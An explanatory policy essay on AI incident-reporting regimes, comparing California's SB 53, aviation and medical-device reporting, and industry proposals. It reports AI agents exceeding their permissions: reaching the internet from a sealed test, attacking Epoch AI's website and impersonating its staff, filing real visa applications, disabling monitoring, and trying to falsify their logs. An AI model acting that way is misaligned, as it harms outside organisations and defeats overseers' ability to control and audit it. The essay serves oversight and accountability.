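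The recommendations would cover more kinds of incident and cut the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The shorter deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI announced its role within a day of establishing it. But with a broader reporting requirement, California could have known about the problem more than a month before the breach. The law would have had to count the unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May as a loss of control, and OpenAI would have had to treat its team's observation as a discovery.

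The Frontier Model Forum's worry about too many minor reports applies here, because agents exceed their permissions in many harmless ways. Which of these cases developers must report will depend largely on how legislators define "loss of control".

The recommendations are not binding. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which reprints Governor Newsom's announcement, also describes two bills he has signed, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. Neither bill widens the duty to report incidents. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and any that pass next year would go to Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra.

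One bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand evidence that developers were taking precautions against harm. Neither proposal was law when Merken and Scarcella wrote in mid-September.

A federal law could strengthen reporting, but it could also leave California's officials with fewer reports than they are entitled to now. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The Office of Emergency Services may also let developers comply with SB 53 by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict, even if that standard does not require them to send anything to California.

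After the Services Australia case, the Australian government accepted the 18 recommendations of a review, but it has so far agreed only to consider making incident reporting mandatory.

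## How to get failures reported and learned from

A duty to report an incident works only if the developer notices it, decides that it qualifies and would rather report it than keep quiet. All of this uses the developer's money or harms its reputation, while most of the benefit goes to other companies and the public.

### Why keeping quiet can pay

Suppose two developers each sell a refund agent that makes 100 severe errors in a million refunds. One developer checks every payment, finds 80 of the errors and publishes them all. The other waits for complaints, finds 10 and publishes 5. Anyone who compares the published counts will conclude that the careful developer's agent is 16 times as dangerous.

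Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. For example, the California attorney general's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own report that its agents could disable monitoring. He is entitled to use that report, but other developers may conclude that being candid will hurt them.

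If money were the only consideration, a developer would report an incident when

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of discovery.

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If an unreported incident has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. A large developer could lose more than that if reporting the incident led to a single lost contract, though the reputational damage from a cover-up could be much greater. A regulator can strengthen the incentive to report by raising the penalty, making discovery more likely or reducing what developers lose by reporting.

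Failures are more likely to come to light when the victim can publish. In the essay *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, the consultant Neely (2026) describes a test that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs ran in October. The firm's agents were given an impossible task, and they attacked Epoch AI's live website in search of answers and impersonated Epoch's staff. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, and Neely thinks each was open because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, but it depends on a victim who notices the failure and wants to talk about it, and a customer who receives €4,000 by mistake may not want to notice or mention it.

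Most voluntary disclosures are slow and incomplete. The security company Manifold collected 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the median delay between the first harmful action and disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Reporting overall is probably worse, since the collection can't include incidents that nobody disclosed.

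Companies can also avoid having to report failures by not looking for them. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer has a reason to do fewer risk assessments if it has to report only what they find and no rule sets how thorough they must be. Wei and Heim cite research on a similar problem, in which firms that fear lawsuits deliberately keep fewer records.

### Seven choices in designing a system

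Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven choices. The table shows these choices for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and for the medical device reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects.

| Choice | Options | ASRS | FDA device reports |
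|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning; accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders or governments | Pilots, air traffic controllers, crew and mechanics, to NASA | Mostly manufacturers, to the regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
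| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for manufacturers |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open for manufacturers |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and publication without names | Publication, inspection and regulatory action |

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. A mechanic who expects a fine is unlikely to admit leaving a bolt loose. Industries therefore tend to run separate systems, in which regulators collect mandatory reports of severe harm and bodies that cannot punish anyone collect voluntary reports.

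Near misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, a company that expects one serious accident in ten years would have about 30 near misses a year to learn from.

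Vague rules and loopholes let companies avoid reporting. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. In the same research, mandatory reporting to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Complaints are an imperfect measure of harm, but these are among the few figures in the review that measure effects other than the number of reports. Wei and Heim did not test which designs prevent the most harm, and they leave open whether other rules would achieve more than incident reporting.

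### Pilots who report their own mistakes

A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots, but it relies on NASA, which has no power over them, to run the system. NASA removes names from the reports, warns the industry about hazards and publishes the reports in a searchable database.

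The pilot also gets some legal protection. According to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a short unsigned commentary, the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations that the pilot reports within ten days. The waiver is much narrower than immunity because it does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It uses flight recorders and other evidence to find the cause, and publishes its findings and recommendations. The NTSB has no regulatory power, but a regulator can turn its recommendations into rules. It lets outside experts and affected companies take part in investigations. Wei and Heim report that companies are more willing to cooperate because they gain access to what investigators learn.

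Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, some with information that no other source provided. This is good evidence that people in aviation trust the system, but weaker evidence that it prevents crashes. Aircraft, training and navigation also improved over those decades, so it is hard to tell how much ASRS improved safety.

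The design also failed to transfer to the railways. NASA runs a similar system there, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. An independent recipient and a promise of confidentiality are evidently not enough if the industry doesn't want to take part.

### Medical devices and missing reports

US manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA when a device may have caused a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again, so the rule covers some near misses. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The manufacturer usually investigates its own device, though the FDA can inspect the company and order a recall.

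Those who report medical device problems to the FDA have less protection than pilots. Under the FDA's rules, a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, but the company's name normally appears with the report in the public MAUDE database. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to.

Even so, many failures never reach the FDA. In 1986, Congress's auditors found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the device problems that occurred in hospitals. Congress extended the duty to report to hospitals in 1990, so that figure is out of date, but the FDA still tells readers not to calculate failure rates from MAUDE, its public database. The public also did not see every report the FDA received. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents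 since 2016 through a channel that bypassed the database. The FDA closed the channel and released the records that year.

Mandatory systems collect far more reports than voluntary ones. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two systems for reporting medical errors in New York. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. Part of the gap is probably because the voluntary system covered only the most serious events.

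MAUDE has helped the FDA spot dangerous devices, but it is hard to show how many injuries the system has prevented. Dixon and Frase offer a more direct example from New York, where officials used mandatory reports to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, though with numbers this small, the drop could easily be chance.

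### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, then publishes even if the company has done nothing. Some companies promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and some pay them.

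Nobody outside the company has to investigate, but publishing a flaw lets other experts check the repair. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, public since 1999, gives each flaw a number so everyone can refer to the same problem. Project Zero reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Project Zero's disclosure deadline may have helped, but the figures come from one team and have no comparison group. Repairs also protect only the people who install them.

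Longpre and other researchers proposed adapting this system to AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want researchers to use a standard flaw report, developers to accept reports on a broad range of problems without threatening legal action, and a coordinating body to pass each report to everyone affected. An outsider who found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models could then report it just once.

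A fixed deadline for publishing flaws works poorly for AI. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but Wei and Heim note that developers may struggle to fix a safety problem within the model itself. If a jailbreak still works after 90 days, publishing its wording would let attackers use it. The coordinating body could instead publish the type of flaw, the models affected and the severity, and hold back the wording until the developers have a defence. The report should also state how often the jailbreak works, because one that succeeds in 2% of attempts needs a different response from one that succeeds in 90%.

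### Seven recommendations and the Hugging Face breach

In September 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations for reporting incidents at the companies that train the most capable models. The Hugging Face breach shows what most of the recommendations would change.

| Recommendation | What happened in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI staff saw agents exceed their limits in May, before any outside company suffered harm |
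| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The breach happened during a test |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's agreement, which limited what they examined |
| Make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent without naming its developer |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators relied on transcripts that OpenAI had kept |
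| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Early warnings stayed inside the company |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Other developers depended on what OpenAI chose to publish |

Compulsory reporting of near misses is the most disputed of these. The Frontier Model Forum worries that it would produce floods of minor reports, and argues that companies would interpret vague definitions differently, making the data inconsistent. A proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reporting compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but keep it voluntary for near misses.

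The FDA's rule on malfunctions suggests a workable compromise in which developers must report a near miss if the same failure could plausibly cause serious harm next time. They would have to report an agent that reaches the open internet from a sealed test. The shop whose clerk cancels a €4,000 refund could report it voluntarily but would not have to.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a structured argument, before releasing a model, that it does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody. For example, a developer that had claimed its model could not help a non-expert find security flaws would have to report the first case in which the model did so.

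Ortega's definition is precise and includes near misses, but it gives developers a reason to make vague claims that are hard to contradict. A regulator would have to reject such claims before release. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the Hugging Face test.

His version would give investigators more power than the NTSB has. Developers would notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could examine the model and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Giving one agency both powers would speed up repairs, but it could also make staff less candid. Aviation keeps investigation and enforcement separate for that reason, and AI regulators should probably do the same.

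### Floods of reports and small firms

Automated systems could produce many near misses. Suppose agents built on one model handle a million refunds a day, and a spending limit blocks one in 1,000. Reporting each blocked refund would produce 1,000 reports a day, nearly all with the same few causes. One report per fault, giving the number of blocked refunds and the total number of refunds, would be far easier to read.

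For a small company, the number of different rules can be a bigger burden than the reports themselves. Wei and Heim count at least 45 US federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, which sometimes overlap, across 22 agencies. A small company needs one short form and one place to send it. The model's developer can do the technical analysis, because it has the staff and more of the records.

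Arnold and Llerena would also relax the deadlines. Only the most severe incidents need an immediate response, and for the rest a developer could send a simple notice at once and a full report after dealing with the problem. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the form is written as if the company has already found the cause. Reporting in stages avoids this problem without delaying the first warning.

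### Three routes for reports

Dixon and Frase recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting under one set of minimum requirements. Each route would catch failures that the others miss. If a developer discovered that agents running on its model could bypass payment limits, it would have to tell the authorities. A shop that noticed one of these agents confusing euros with cents could report it voluntarily, and a customer whose refund went to a stranger could report that through a public website. The body receiving the reports could then connect them, provided the model had the same name in all three.

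Independent reporting also helps when there is no large developer to report an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that models anyone can download urgently need it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from one device to the next. The company that released a downloaded model may never learn how somebody is using it, so the victim's report may be the only one.

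### What a safe harbour should protect

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish someone for information they volunteer. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court, though they may act differently in practice.

If protection is too generous, a developer could escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it. A better rule would follow ASRS. A developer that promptly reported an inadvertent failure would avoid or reduce the regulator's fine, but would still have to compensate victims. It would get no protection if it had hidden earlier warnings. Victims could not use the report itself as evidence, but they could still use the underlying logs.

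IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests a financial incentive. Developers would pay a bond when they joined a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. But a developer that reports no failures may have had none or may have hidden them, so whoever held the bond would need to inspect the developer's records before returning the money.

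### Sharing within the industry

The Frontier Model Forum supports its members' information-sharing agreement with legal safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. It plans to admit other developers and explore sharing with governments. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the details of how members use the agreement are unclear.

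The Forum also says joining a sharing scheme should not expose members to legal duties to report what they share. This would encourage frank discussion, but a company that shares an incident with competitors should still always report it to a regulator when the law requires it.

A larger group has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would cover a wider range of companies. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, belong to the coalition behind the proposal. Members would report agents that break into other organisations' systems or leak confidential information, as well as some near misses. They would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

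| Step | SAFE's proposed deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive adds a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. If these rules had covered the Services Australia case, OpenAI could not have waited until mid-September to tell an agency about an intrusion it had discovered in August.

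Nvidia told Axios that SAFE follows the model of NASA's aviation system, but SAFE has no formal safe harbour. The coalition expects companies to take part because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats. That expectation may be too optimistic, because warning others about an attacker is much easier than admitting that your own agent was the attacker. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that no single company or part of the industry should control the exchange's findings. This would help if the final version guarantees it.

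Governments have started to build their own reporting channels. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a process for this.

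Later that month, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* says that countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. Wong also wants lessons from the governments and businesses that use the models, since they see failures that developers may not.

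### How much the public should see

A report that only a regulator reads can include trade secrets, details of unfixed flaws and frank guesses about what caused the failure. But the public has to trust the regulator to act on it, and Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make the regulators look bad. Arnold and Llerena argue for more openness because outside experts, including employees of rival developers, quickly identified important questions about the Hugging Face breach. An official without AI specialists on staff might not have asked those questions.

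Publication also lets customers protect themselves. If an agent sometimes confuses euros with cents, a shop needs to know before the agent empties the shop's account, and it can't learn this from a confidential government file.

What to publish, and when, should depend on the kind of report. For serious incidents, there is a strong case for publishing the developer's name, the cause and the repairs, with a delay if attackers could still exploit a flaw. Reports of near misses could stay confidential, with the body that receives them publishing the lessons without names. For software flaws, coordinated disclosure already provides a suitable process, in which the flaw is repaired before it is published.

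If customers or regulators rank developers by their number of published incidents, the easiest way for a developer to improve its rank is to report fewer. Ranking developers by the share of incidents they discover themselves would reward monitoring, but a developer could inflate its share by reporting trivial faults it had found. An auditor who checks a random sample of a developer's logs against its reports would be harder to fool.

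### Where the aviation comparison weakens

The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects individual pilots, who are hard to identify once NASA has removed their names. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so the technical details in an anonymous near-miss report could still identify the developer. Removing those details would protect the company but might leave too little for others to learn from.

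Wei and Heim add that labor unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, whereas AI companies have almost no unions. AI developers are also reluctant to share technical information with competitors, and harm from a general-purpose model can occur in any industry. A close relationship between developers and their regulator might encourage more reports but could also make the regulator too sympathetic to the developers.

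Reporting is in some ways more valuable in AI than in aviation, because a faulty model can make the same mistake at thousands of businesses on the same day, while a pilot's mistake affects one flight. One early report could prevent many of those failures, and one repair could reach every customer at once. But lessons may go out of date sooner, because developers replace models far more often than airlines replace aircraft.

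The evidence is also harder to protect. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the harness could serve as an agent's flight recorder because it can see everything the agent does. A pilot can't normally rewrite the flight recorder during a flight, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to falsify their logs. An AI flight recorder would need to store its records on a separate system that the agent cannot change.
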